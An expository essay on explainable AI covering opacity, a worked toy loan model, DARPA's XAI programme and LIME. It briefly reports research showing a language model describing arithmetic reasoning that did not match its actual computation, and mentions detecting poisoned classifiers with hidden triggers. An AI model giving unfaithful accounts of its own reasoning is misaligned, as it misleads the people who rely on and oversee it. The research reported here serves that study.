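# Explainable AI as a Response to Opacity: Its Aims and the Limits of Explaining a Decision's Logic

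## What opacity is and why people ask for explanations

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use the systems or are affected by the results. The field exists because many of these systems are opaque. A person can see the input and the output of such a system, often called a "black box", without knowing how or why one led to the other. This opacity matters because the systems are used in decisions that can seriously affect people's lives. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, lists bail hearings, medical diagnoses and recruitment among the procedures that now often rely on them.

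### How a learned model reaches a decision

A programmer who writes a lending rule by hand can say what the rule is, but in machine learning nobody writes the rule. Developers start with records of past applicants (income, age, home address, whether they repaid) and choose a type of model with many adjustable values, called parameters. A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit the records. The trained model then takes a new applicant's details as numbers and combines them with the parameters in a long calculation to estimate risk. Zednik (2019) uses a loan assessor like this as an example in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. He points out that its developers choose the architecture, the algorithm and the data, but not the final parameter values, so they only partly determine how the system solves its problem.

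Developers can usually read a model's parameter values, but according to Zednik they are often the first to ask for an explanation. One reason is that what each parameter contributes depends on the others. Another is that a neural network (a model built from layers of simple units, each layer feeding the next) may form internal representations that match no single parameter, and perhaps nothing people have a word for. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) calls this "representational opacity", a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies large language models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as often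 difficult to predict, "even for developers".

A toy case makes the problem easier to handle. Suppose a lender's model uses three facts about each applicant, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false): I for a stable income, M for a missed payment, A for a recent move. It computes

score = 60 + 10·I − 20·M − 10·A − 20·M·A

and the lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. One applicant has no stable income, has missed a payment and has recently moved, so I = 0, M = 1 and A = 1. Her score is 60 − 20 − 10 − 20 = 10, and the lender refuses her.

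The formula stands in for a model that nobody can read. It is in plain view here only so that anyone can check an explanation of the refusal against what the model computed. With three yes-or-no inputs there are eight possible applicants:

| Stable income (I) | Missed payment (M) | Recent move (A) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 70 | approve |
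| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 40 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | refuse |

A missed payment alone takes off 20 points and a recent move alone takes off 10, but the two together take off 50, because the last term of the formula, M·A, takes off another 20 only when both are present. So even in a model this small, we can't say how much the missed payment counted without knowing whether there was also a recent move. A large network has an enormous number of such interactions.

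### Humphreys's definition

Most of the literature starts from the definition of opacity in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. On this definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if and only if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", that is, the elements that matter for knowledge of the process. Humphreys also called a process *essentially* opaque to someone if, given the nature of that person, it is impossible for them to know all those elements. He argued that most simulations are essentially opaque to every human being, since they run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to retrace.

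For Humphreys, which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. His example of a mathematical proof shows that relevance can also depend on the person, since one reader may take a step to be part of what justifies the theorem while another finds the same step too trivial to count. Zednik makes the idea more usable by counting an element as relevant when the person can cite it to explain the output or some other part of the process. He also takes the "impossible" in essential opacity to be a practical matter of time, money and computing power. Better tools can therefore reduce the number of systems that are essentially opaque, though some may remain so.

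If "all" is taken literally, nearly every machine is opaque to nearly everyone. Vaassen's version avoids this by calling a system opaque to a person *to the extent that* the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. This allows for degrees, which is closer to how people talk. If the refused applicant learns only that her missed payment counted against her, the system is still less opaque to her than it was. Below, "opacity" means a person's partial or complete inability to know how or why a system reached its output.

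### Where opacity comes from

People can be in that condition for quite different reasons. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), named three sources, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. (Burrell never quite defines opacity itself, as the essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* complains, and her source in scale and complexity is close to what Humphreys had already described.)

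COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is opaque because it is secret. Outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary, though its documentation indicates that it is not too complex for a person to follow. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which focuses mainly on soldiers, describes systems that are understandable in principle but opaque in practice to users who lack the expertise to interrogate them. Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, imagine a deep learning model that helps radiologists find abnormalities in chest X-rays. Its scale makes it opaque, and not even its developers can interpret its internal logic.

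Disclosure would cure secrecy, and training or plainer language would help with missing expertise, but neither does much about a network with millions of interacting parameters. Herrera and Calderón call the curable kind "accidental" opacity and illustrate it with a welfare agency that sends unexplained automated rejections. An audit finds unclear language, missing documentation and no way to appeal. The agency responds by giving specific reasons for each denial, citing the rules and adding a way to appeal, while the system stays as complex as before. The case is invented, but it is a useful caution against too much enthusiasm for technical methods, since some of what people resent as a black box is an institution's failure to explain its decisions properly.

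In *Deep opacity in AI*, Vincent Müller (2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks knowledge of the system and whether anyone could get it. In shallow opacity, the affected person does not know what the system does but the institution could find out, as when a bank tells a customer only that "the system has decided". This kind of opacity is an exercise of power and does not require machine learning. In standard opacity, the experts lack the knowledge too. The programmers of a neural network do not know how the patterns it extracted from its data came about, and may not know even after research. In deep opacity, the analysts cannot possibly know what the system might do. Müller's example is an anonymised dataset. Its owners can establish what today's methods reveal about the people in it, but not what future methods will reveal or what someone could learn by combining it with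 another dataset.

Deep opacity differs from the other kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* mentions it alongside Humphreys's essential opacity, but Humphreys was writing about a process that has already run and whose steps are too much for a person to follow. Müller's example of anonymised data concerns what *could* be extracted from the data, by methods that may not exist yet. Even a good explanation of one refused loan does not address this. Most XAI techniques address standard opacity.

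### Opaque to whom, and about what

All of these accounts treat opacity as a relation between a system and a person, and Zednik works out the consequences in most detail. He borrows a list of six roles around a system from Tomsett and colleagues and applies it to the loan assessor. The operator is the bank teller who types in the details and must know, for instance, that the year comes first in a date of birth. The executor is the back-office employee who makes the decision and needs to know that an output of 0.794 means high risk. The decision-subject is the applicant. The data-subjects are earlier applicants whose records were used to train the system, and they may want to know what the bank holds on them. Examiners, such as regulators, need to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Creators, the engineers, need to know which internal variables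 to change if it has.

These people need different facts and also ask different questions. Zednik distinguishes what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the system it happens. The teller mostly asks *what*, and engineers need to know *how*. The applicant and the regulator ask *why*, by which Zednik means which regularity in the world the system's behaviour tracks, such as a link between low income and default. Answering them can mean studying the environment the system learned from, perhaps without ever looking inside the system, and a complete printout of its parameters would not answer the applicant's question.

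Opacity also depends on time, as Humphreys's definition allows. A person who understood a system can later find it opaque without having forgotten anything. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) study cases where a developer retrains a model and the same input then yields a different output. Users who had learned when to trust the old version cannot say what changed. Sometimes nobody kept a usable record of the change. In other cases a record exists, but it is too technical to help, or a clinician in the middle of acute care has no realistic chance to read it.

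### Kinds of explanation

An explanation of a decision's logic is an account of how a system turned its inputs into its output. Developers can provide one by building an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read and follow directly. The loan formula would count if the lender published it. Or they can leave the model as it is and produce a post hoc explanation after training, using a separate method or the model's own later commentary. Some post hoc methods give each input a number for its share in the output (feature attribution), and others identify which changes to the input would have changed the output (counterfactual explanation). Zednik describes this as a choice between avoiding the black box problem and trying to solve it.

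A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, and a *local* one covers a single output. In the lender's case, the formula or the table of eight applicants is global, and the sum that gives this applicant a score of 10 is local. People go wrong when they treat a local explanation as a global one. Her missed payment weighed heavily against her, but that doesn't mean the lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment. An applicant who has missed one but has a stable income and no recent move scores 50 and gets the loan.

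Explanations can also be wrong, and a wrong one may be very convincing. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually computed, and *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to a person. Suppose the lender's letter gave unstable income as the main reason for the refusal. Most people would believe it. But income counts for only 10 points in the formula, and even with a stable income the applicant would have scored 20 and been refused.

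The same gap occurs in real systems. Researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside their language model Claude as it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that determined the last digit exactly. When they asked Claude how it got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one, which did not match the tracing. A user who saw only this reply would have had no reason to doubt it, because carrying the one is a valid way to add. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

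### What people want when they ask why

When the refused applicant asks the lender why, she may simply want some intelligibility, meaning a grasp of the system good enough to predict what it will do. But she may also want other things, and an answer that meets one of these demands may not help with the others.

The lender's own staff mostly want to know whether they can rely on the score. Doboszewski and Elder argue that people can establish that an opaque method is reliable without explaining it, provided other methods independently check its results. Their example is astronomers who reconstruct images of black holes, and they see little need to push for explainable models in such settings. People trusted microscopes on similar grounds. The argument is persuasive where independent checks exist, but a lender may not have them, because it sees whether the people it approved repay but not whether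 the people it refused would have.

A regulator wants to check for unfairness. Opacity directly hinders this, because bias is hard to detect in a system whose workings nobody can inspect. The applicant may want to contest the decision, and Vaassen notes that a result is harder to question when one cannot point to where the process went wrong. If the missed payment was a clerical error, she needs to know that it counted against her before she can complain about it.

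Vaassen adds that people need to know how to get a different result next time, a demand he thinks most of the literature has missed. An algorithm could be reliable, fair and trusted, with outcomes that people can have double-checked, and still leave them without this knowledge, unable to plan their lives around decisions that shape them. They would lack what is usually called *recourse*, a course of action by which they can obtain a better decision. Vaassen notes that a survey of over a hundred texts on explainable AI lists twenty-eight things people want from it, but not this one.

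Vaassen reports an objection from Zerilli and colleagues that demanding full transparency from machines applies a double standard, since we accept the rulings of judges and committees without knowing how their brains work. He accepts much of this objection. A hiring committee can explain a rejection by saying that the references were unconvincing, without describing its members' neurons, and an equally coarse explanation might be enough for an algorithm. But the committee's explanation is about what its members believed and wanted, and many philosophers deny that current AI systems have beliefs or aims. Vaassen therefore proposes asking for causes at a useful level of detail, such as the quality of the references, regardless of how the system encodes them.

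That still leaves the demand to hold someone to account, which Müller sees as the root of the worry about opacity. He argues that people who ask "why?" about a rejected credit application want to know the reasons that justify the decision as well as its causes, because that is what they expect from one another. He expects the people who used the AI system, not the system itself, to be able to explain the decisions they based on it. The applicant could have the whole formula, check the sum, agree that it comes to 10, and still want someone at the bank to tell her why a recent move should make a missed payment count for more.

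## What DARPA's explainable AI programme promised and found

### Expert systems that printed their rules

An applicant who asks why a recent move should make a missed payment count for more is asking whether a rule is sound. Users asked AI programs the same kind of question in the 1970s, when programs still reasoned with rules that people had written. At Stanford, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists) with several hundred if-then rules, to advise doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type WHY, and it printed the rule it was trying to apply. Once it had reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules behind it. These printouts were faithful because they showed the rules the program had run.

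A faithful trace can still leave out what the doctor wants to know. One of MYCIN's rules excluded tetracycline for children under eight. The drug can permanently stain developing teeth, but nobody had put that fact into the program, so no trace could contain it. William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN and decades later on DARPA's programme, used this rule to argue that an expert system cannot teach anyone without the knowledge behind its rules.

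William Swartout built XPLAIN in the early 1980s to supply that kind of knowledge. He had studied a program for advising doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program could list its steps but not the reasons for them, because the programmer had never put those reasons into the code. XPLAIN started from causal facts about the body and general principles of treatment, such as lowering the dose when a finding makes the drug more dangerous. It derived the advice program from these and kept a record of the derivation. If a doctor wanted to know why the program needed the calcium level in the blood, XPLAIN could produce the explanation that high calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so a patient with high calcium should get less of the drug. The method works only if someone has written down the facts and principles, which nobody has done for a learned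 model like the lender's.

The name "explainable AI" came later, in 2004, when Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso used it for part of Full Spectrum Command, a game that the US Army used to train company commanders. After a mission, the player could pick a simulated soldier and use a menu to ask what he had been doing and why.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, turned explainable AI from a name into a funded research field. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, its call for proposals dated 10 August 2016, cites Shortliffe, Swartout and van Lent as forerunners but describes the early systems as too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Machine learning had overtaken them, and DARPA saw the shortage of explanations as partly a result of AI's success.

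### Six questions from the user

The day after the call came out, its manager David Gunning presented the programme to prospective bidders. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed six questions that a user could not get answered by the systems of the time:

- why the system did what it did
- why it did not do something different
- in which cases it succeeds
- in which cases it fails
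- when the user can trust it
- how the user can put a mistake right

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands dealt mainly with "Why did you do that?". Only that question and "Why not something else?" concern a single decision. A user who asks when the system fails or when to trust it needs to know how it behaves in general, including in cases nobody has seen yet. DARPA ranked explaining individual decisions as the most basic of these demands and conveying the model's overall strengths and weaknesses as harder. Enabling users to correct mistakes was beyond most machine learning techniques of the day, and Gunning's slides list it as "extra credit". The slides also match each question with something the user should be able to say afterwards. For "How do I correct an error?", that is only "I know why you erred", which doesn't mean the user can fix the error.

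The programme aimed to let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One is an intelligence analyst who must decide which recommendations to pursue, and which are false alarms, when an algorithm searches large collections of data. The other is an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and must decide which missions to trust it with. Both work with the system, unlike the loan applicant, who is subject to its decision.

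Two years into the work, Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that DARPA had preferred the word "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations and to draw on what psychologists know about how people explain things to one another. This choice meant that a method was judged by whether it helped the people who used it, so researchers had to test methods in experiments on people.

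### Three strategies and eleven teams

DARPA suggested three ways to build a more explainable system. *Deep explanation* meant changing a neural network's design or training so that it learned features people can recognise, or training a second network to produce explanations, much as other networks already captioned images. *Interpretable models* meant using a different kind of model with a readable structure, such as a list of rules. *Model induction* meant leaving the original model unchanged and fitting a simpler model to its inputs and outputs, as the method LIME already did.

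To apply the last of these to the lender's model, a researcher could run all eight kinds of applicant through it and look for a short rule that gives nearly the same results. The rule "Refuse anyone who has missed a payment" matches the model's decision for seven of the eight. The exception is that the model approves the applicant who has missed a payment but has a stable income and hasn't moved recently.

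DARPA wanted a range of methods because it assumed that the most accurate models were usually the hardest to explain. Gunning expected to fund eight to twelve development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, every one of them combining experts in machine learning with experts in human-computer interaction. DARPA chose eleven, and work began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha described their approaches as follows:

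| Team | How it made the model explainable | What the user received |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Trained extra networks to explain a network's output, and built networks with an explicit structure | Explanations chosen with the user's beliefs in mind |
| Charles River Analytics | Added and removed concepts in experiments on a trained model, then built a causal model of the effects | A narrative of the main influences on the output |
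| UCLA | Combined networks with graphs of a scene's parts, timing and causes | A dialogue about parts, causes and the system's goals |
| Oregon State | Wrote programs with choice points for a network to fill in | Pictures and text for browsing thousands of decisions |
| PARC | Put a layer of human-usable concepts between a simulated drone's network and the user | A map that divides the flight into explainable segments |
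| Carnegie Mellon | Designed more explainable agents, and methods for existing black-box ones | Plain-language descriptions of an agent's behaviour |
| SRI International | Used networks that pick out the evidence for an answer | A written justification with visual evidence |
| Raytheon BBN | Matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels | Sentences, pictures and similar past cases |
| UT Dallas | Used probabilistic logic models, a family that includes decision trees | A display in which the user can debug the model |
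| Texas A&M | Trained a simple model to mimic a deep one | Heat maps and clusters of topics |
| Rutgers | Selected the training examples that best teach a person how the model decides | The examples themselves |

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. Its first job was to summarise existing theories for the developers. It was then supposed to turn those theories into a computational model that predicted how effective an explanation would be, and to check the predictions against the developers' results.

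### From explanation to appropriate trust

The IHMC team also drew up a model of what happens when a person receives an explanation, and the programme's evaluators used it to decide what to measure. Written out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. The system gives the user a good explanation of its output.
2. The explanation improves the user's mental model, meaning their picture of how the system works and what it will do.
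3. A user with a better mental model performs the task better.
4. That user also learns when to trust the system and when to doubt it, so that their initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust.
5. Appropriate trust leads to appropriate use.

None of these steps is automatic, and Gunning and Aha acknowledge that the process can lower a user's performance or produce inappropriate trust. Each step therefore needs its own test. Researchers can check an explanation against criteria for a good one and ask users how satisfied they are with it. They can test a user's mental model by asking the user to predict what the system will do in new situations. To test performance and trust, they have to observe whether people accept the system's right outputs and reject its wrong ones while working with it.

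These tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Suppose a loan officer has to catch the lender's mistakes, and her only explanation is the rule "refuse anyone who has missed a payment". She might find the rule clear and rate it highly. She would predict the model correctly for seven of the eight kinds of applicant, which would suggest she has a good mental model. But the eighth kind has missed a payment and is still approved, with a score of exactly 50, so she would take the approval for an error. If many such applicants came in, she would often overrule the model when it had applied its formula correctly.

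Measuring a mental model is awkward. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), from the psychology team's work, describes methods meant to be quick and easy to score. One compares a user's drawn diagram of the system with an expert's. Another, ShadowBox Lite, has users explain the system to themselves and then shows them an expert's list of good and bad points. Asking people whether they understand isn't enough, because they sometimes overestimate their understanding of complex causal systems.

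It is also hard to establish that an explanation is good. Gunning and Aha list five categories for measuring whether explanations are effective, but only users' own ratings cover accuracy. A user who cannot see inside the model has no way to rate accuracy, and could form a confident but useless mental model from an explanation that is merely plausible. A check for faithfulness could come under "explanation goodness", but Gunning and Aha define that only as meeting the criteria for a good explanation.

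The planned experiments were otherwise careful. Some participants would use the new system with full explanations, some with partial ones and some with none, while a control group would use a standard system that could not produce explanations. The group using the new system without explanations matters because the teams were changing the models as well as adding explanations. If people did better with an explainable system than with the standard one, the cause might be a better model.

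### Plans that the programme dropped

The programme ended in 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports about 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 took part on their own, many through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

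These large numbers come from separate studies rather than one large experiment. DARPA had planned to spend the second phase testing all the developers' systems on common problems set by the government's evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory, and Gunning had encouraged bidders to think of problems that could grow into an international competition. The programme dropped this plan early because, Gunning and colleagues explain, exploring many approaches in many domains seemed more valuable. The laboratory instead developed a scoring system for the design of each user study, including the task, the choice of users and the data analysis. This probably improved the studies, but nobody could say whether Rutgers's examples worked better than Raytheon's sentences, because the two teams had tested different people on different tasks.

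The psychology team did not produce its computational model either. Gunning and colleagues call the model "a bridge too far", though the team's descriptive account of the explanation process did guide the evaluations. A working model would have let developers estimate in advance whether an explanation would help an analyst. Instead, they have to test explanations on analysts, and Gunning and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard.

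### What the user studies found

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's last manager, lists six lessons from the studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially valuable for unusual cases. The effort of interpreting explanations could make people perform worse. Measurements could change over time. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved.

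Users' preference for explanations is the weakest evidence of these, because people can like an explanation that teaches them nothing. The finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong matters more, since appropriate trust depends on noticing errors. The finding about effort suggests that more explanation isn't always better.

Turek credits only the lesson about advice to a particular team, at UC Berkeley. The researchers let people give a self-driving system rules in ordinary language, which added knowledge of the world that the algorithm had not learned. Both safety and trust improved. The result is encouraging, but it concerns control as much as explanation, because users could change what the car did. It also doesn't show whether people trusted the car in the right situations, though a safer car does deserve more trust.

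Oregon State's researchers described their work in unusual detail, including the disappointing results. In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues began with a study in which 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game. The AI was a reinforcement learning agent, meaning it had learned by trial and error which actions bring rewards. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's next move and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen the agent attended to. A third saw bars showing which kinds of reward the agent expected from each action, and a fourth saw both. At the end of the two-hour session, all participants wrote down how they thought the agent worked.

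Only the group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw none. The reward bars helped more than the maps with predicting moves, but in every group success varied widely from one decision to the next. Participants showed no sign of improving with practice. So an explanation can help people describe a system without making them reliably better at predicting it, although both are signs of a good mental model under the IHMC model.

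The team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of the agent because it lacked a consistent model of its world. They built a new agent that learns a model of the game and plans by looking ahead, and compared it with one that does neither. The 11 people who studied the planning agent made 48 statements about its reasoning that drew on the explanations, while the 11 who studied the other agent made 20. The study was small, used university students, and did not measure how many of the statements were correct. The team's suspicion is still plausible, and a second team reached a similar conclusion. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports from the Charles River project that many apparently high-performing agents were extremely brittle and poorly suited to explanation. If an agent's success depends on accidental features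 of its environment, a faithful account of its decisions may contain nothing that helps a person predict the next one.

Druce and colleagues also found that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them. This is a serious problem for the IHMC model because an explanation usually reaches someone who already has a theory about the system, and they have to give up that theory before the explanation can improve anything. The researchers found that causal models made rich explanations possible, but that it was not always obvious how to present them.

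Oregon State's most practical result came from changing how people used the explanations. The researchers adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. Users first say what they think the agent should do, then watch, describe what happened, work out why, and suggest changes. In the final study, experienced players looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning. All of them had the same explanations, but only some used the procedure. Those who did found significantly more of the real flaws, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. Dodge and colleagues did not separately test how much of the gain came from having people commit to a prediction first.

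Other teams had successes with specialists. The Rutgers researchers worked with GE Healthcare on a system that detects a collapsed lung in medical images, and explained its decisions with examples from its training images. According to Turek, radiologists in the study could predict the algorithm better than they could predict the condition. They had come to understand the algorithm, but the finding doesn't show that they diagnosed patients any better. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers built a tool for finding classifiers that an attacker has "poisoned" by planting a hidden trigger that causes wrong outputs. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than the automated detectors alone. The tool also revealed that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

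### Explanations that improve the model

The programme began with the assumption that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. By the end, Gunning and colleagues had found some evidence that explainability can improve performance. They reason that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance, which may lead it to better representations of the world. They add that this may not hold in all cases, and that researchers still need to work out when it does.

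The figures Turek gives come from a somewhat different technique, UC Berkeley's "guided zoom". It compares the parts of an image that led to a classifier's first prediction with the evidence the classifier relied on in training. If they don't match, the technique can correct the prediction. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird images, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are modest, and no person reads the explanation. They are evidence that methods developed for explanation can have other uses, but they provide little evidence about whether an explanation that suits a person also suits the model.

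Gunning and colleagues concluded that explainable AI has no universal solution, since different users need different explanations. A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board. Gunning and colleagues judged that a system able to adapt to its audience in this way was well beyond the state of the art in 2021. Zednik's six roles around the loan assessor also suggest that explanations need to vary with the audience. DARPA's programme further found that even for a single kind of user, such as a player judging a game-playing agent, the best explanation can change from one decision to the next.

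### Accuracy and accountability as separate demands

Also in 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. The explanation should be meaningful to the people it is for. The explanation should also accurately reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth principle, which NIST calls "knowledge limits", is that the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

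NIST's principles fill the gap in DARPA's measures by treating meaning and accuracy as separate requirements, which can conflict. The lender's full formula is perfectly accurate but would mean little to many applicants, while the one-line rule about missed payments is easy to grasp but wrong for one kind of applicant. DARPA also wanted users to learn when the system fails, whereas NIST's principle of knowledge limits calls for the system to recognise such cases itself and withhold its output, which would spare users much of that work if it were reliable.

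Both frameworks are about explanations and the people who receive them. In 2018, AI4People, a European initiative led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, proposed a broader ethical framework. It took four principles from bioethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, *explicability*, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

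DARPA's chain of premises does not address the second question. It ends with a user who relies on the system in the right cases, and it leaves out the people affected by those cases. It is reasonable to link the two demands, since it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a process that nobody can follow. But using a single word for both makes it easy to suppose that an institution that has met the first has also met the second.

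### DARPA's return to the problem

The US government returned to the subject in July 2025, when its AI Action Plan called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. As Breaking Defense reported, the plan says technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The complaint had barely changed in the nine years since DARPA's first call, although it now concerned large language models.

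The resulting programme is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. University teams are to do the research using computing power and models on the scale of those at the leading AI companies, which few universities could afford alone. NSF announced that a nonprofit would run a forum of universities, companies and government bodies from summer 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge* page records nearly 130 responses to a first request for information.

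DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) report sets out fifteen research challenges, five of them on interpretability. It describes many current methods as giving only correlational insight, such as "this feature mattered". One challenge is therefore to develop tests of which internal mechanisms *cause* a decision and how those mechanisms behave under stress. Another is to explain whole sequences of actions by AI agents that plan, use tools and update their memories. A third concerns failures that appear only after a long series of interactions, where investigators may have to trace the cause without access to the model's internals. The other two cover automated explanation and the evaluation of AI systems whose scientific work surpasses human expertise.

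DARPA breaks most clearly with the first programme on automated explanation. In its 2016 call, it welcomed research into methods that would "rationalize" a system's reasoning by generating plausible explanations of it. It now wants systems that generate explanations suited to each user's role, because experts cannot analyse every output of every model by hand. But it warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, so it requires continuous verification of the explanations. DARPA also now wants researchers to measure interpretability methods on rigorous benchmarks that reflect real missions, which may bring back some of the comparison between methods that the first programme gave up.

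## The forms an explanation of a decision's logic can take

DARPA's teams gave their users heat maps, sentences, dialogues and training examples. A decision made from a short list of facts, such as a loan decision, can be explained more exactly. The lender can publish the model if people can read it. Otherwise, the lender can fit a simpler model that imitates it near one applicant, divide her score among the facts about her, or tell her what would have had to be different for her to get the loan. Each of these has a formula that anyone can check on the refused applicant. She has no stable income (I = 0), a missed payment (M = 1) and a recent move (A = 1), and she scored 10 when she needed 50.

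### The readable model

The broadest explanation is the lender's formula, 60 + 10·I − 20·M − 10·A − 20·M·A, which shows what the model does with any applicant. Someone who cares only about the decisions can shorten it to a rule: refuse anyone who has missed a payment and who also moved recently or lacks a stable income. This rule gives the same decision as the formula for all eight kinds of applicant.

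Nobody has to write such rules by hand, because an algorithm can search for them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, sets out the task in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). The algorithm looks for the model that minimises

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of conditions in the model)

where λ is the amount of error the developer would accept to save one condition. Suppose the eight decisions in the lender's table were the training cases. "Refuse anyone who has missed a payment" has one condition and gets one case in eight wrong, which costs 0.125 + λ. The full rule has three conditions and no errors, which costs 3λ. With λ at 0.01 the full rule wins, and with λ at 0.1 the short one does. So a person decides how much accuracy a simpler rule is worth.

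The search is hard for real data, but Rudin reports that an algorithm called CORELS finished it in under a minute on criminal records from Broward County, Florida. The three rules it found predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate on those records as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

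Even with a readable model, someone has to choose what to tell the applicant. The lender's rule contains two combinations that are each enough for a refusal: a missed payment with a recent move, and a missed payment with no stable income. The applicant meets both. Rudin suggests that a lender with such a model need show a refused client only one of the combinations she meets, since one is enough for a refusal. But if the lender told her only about the missed payment and the move, she might reasonably conclude that she would have got the loan if she hadn't moved. In that case she would have scored 40, and the lender would still have refused her.

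### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

Most people who use post hoc methods start from a model they cannot read. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", treats that model as a black box and experiments on it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to find a simple formula that only needs to imitate the model near the case being explained.

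The method makes many variations of the case by changing some of its inputs, and runs each variation through the model. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and counts the variations closest to the original case most heavily. In symbols, it chooses the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the model's output for the variation z, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the original case grows. The width σ sets how quickly the weight shrinks, and so how large the neighbourhood is. People call the fitted formula a *local surrogate*.

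To explain a text classifier's decision, LIME varies the text by leaving out words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

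The lender's model has only eight possible inputs, so there is no need to sample. Fitting a weighted sum to all eight equally gives

65 + 10·I − 30·M − 20·A

This surrogate is off by exactly 5 points for every applicant. It gives the refused applicant 15 rather than 10, and it would turn away the two kinds of applicant whom the model approves with a score of exactly 50. Fitting only to her and her nearest neighbours, meaning the three applicants who differ from her in a single fact, gives

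80 + 10·I − 40·M − 30·A

This one is exactly right for those four applicants but 20 points too high for anyone with neither a missed payment nor a recent move. LIME's own weights fall between the two. With σ = 1 and ordinary geometric distance, the coefficients for M and A are about −34.6 and −24.6.

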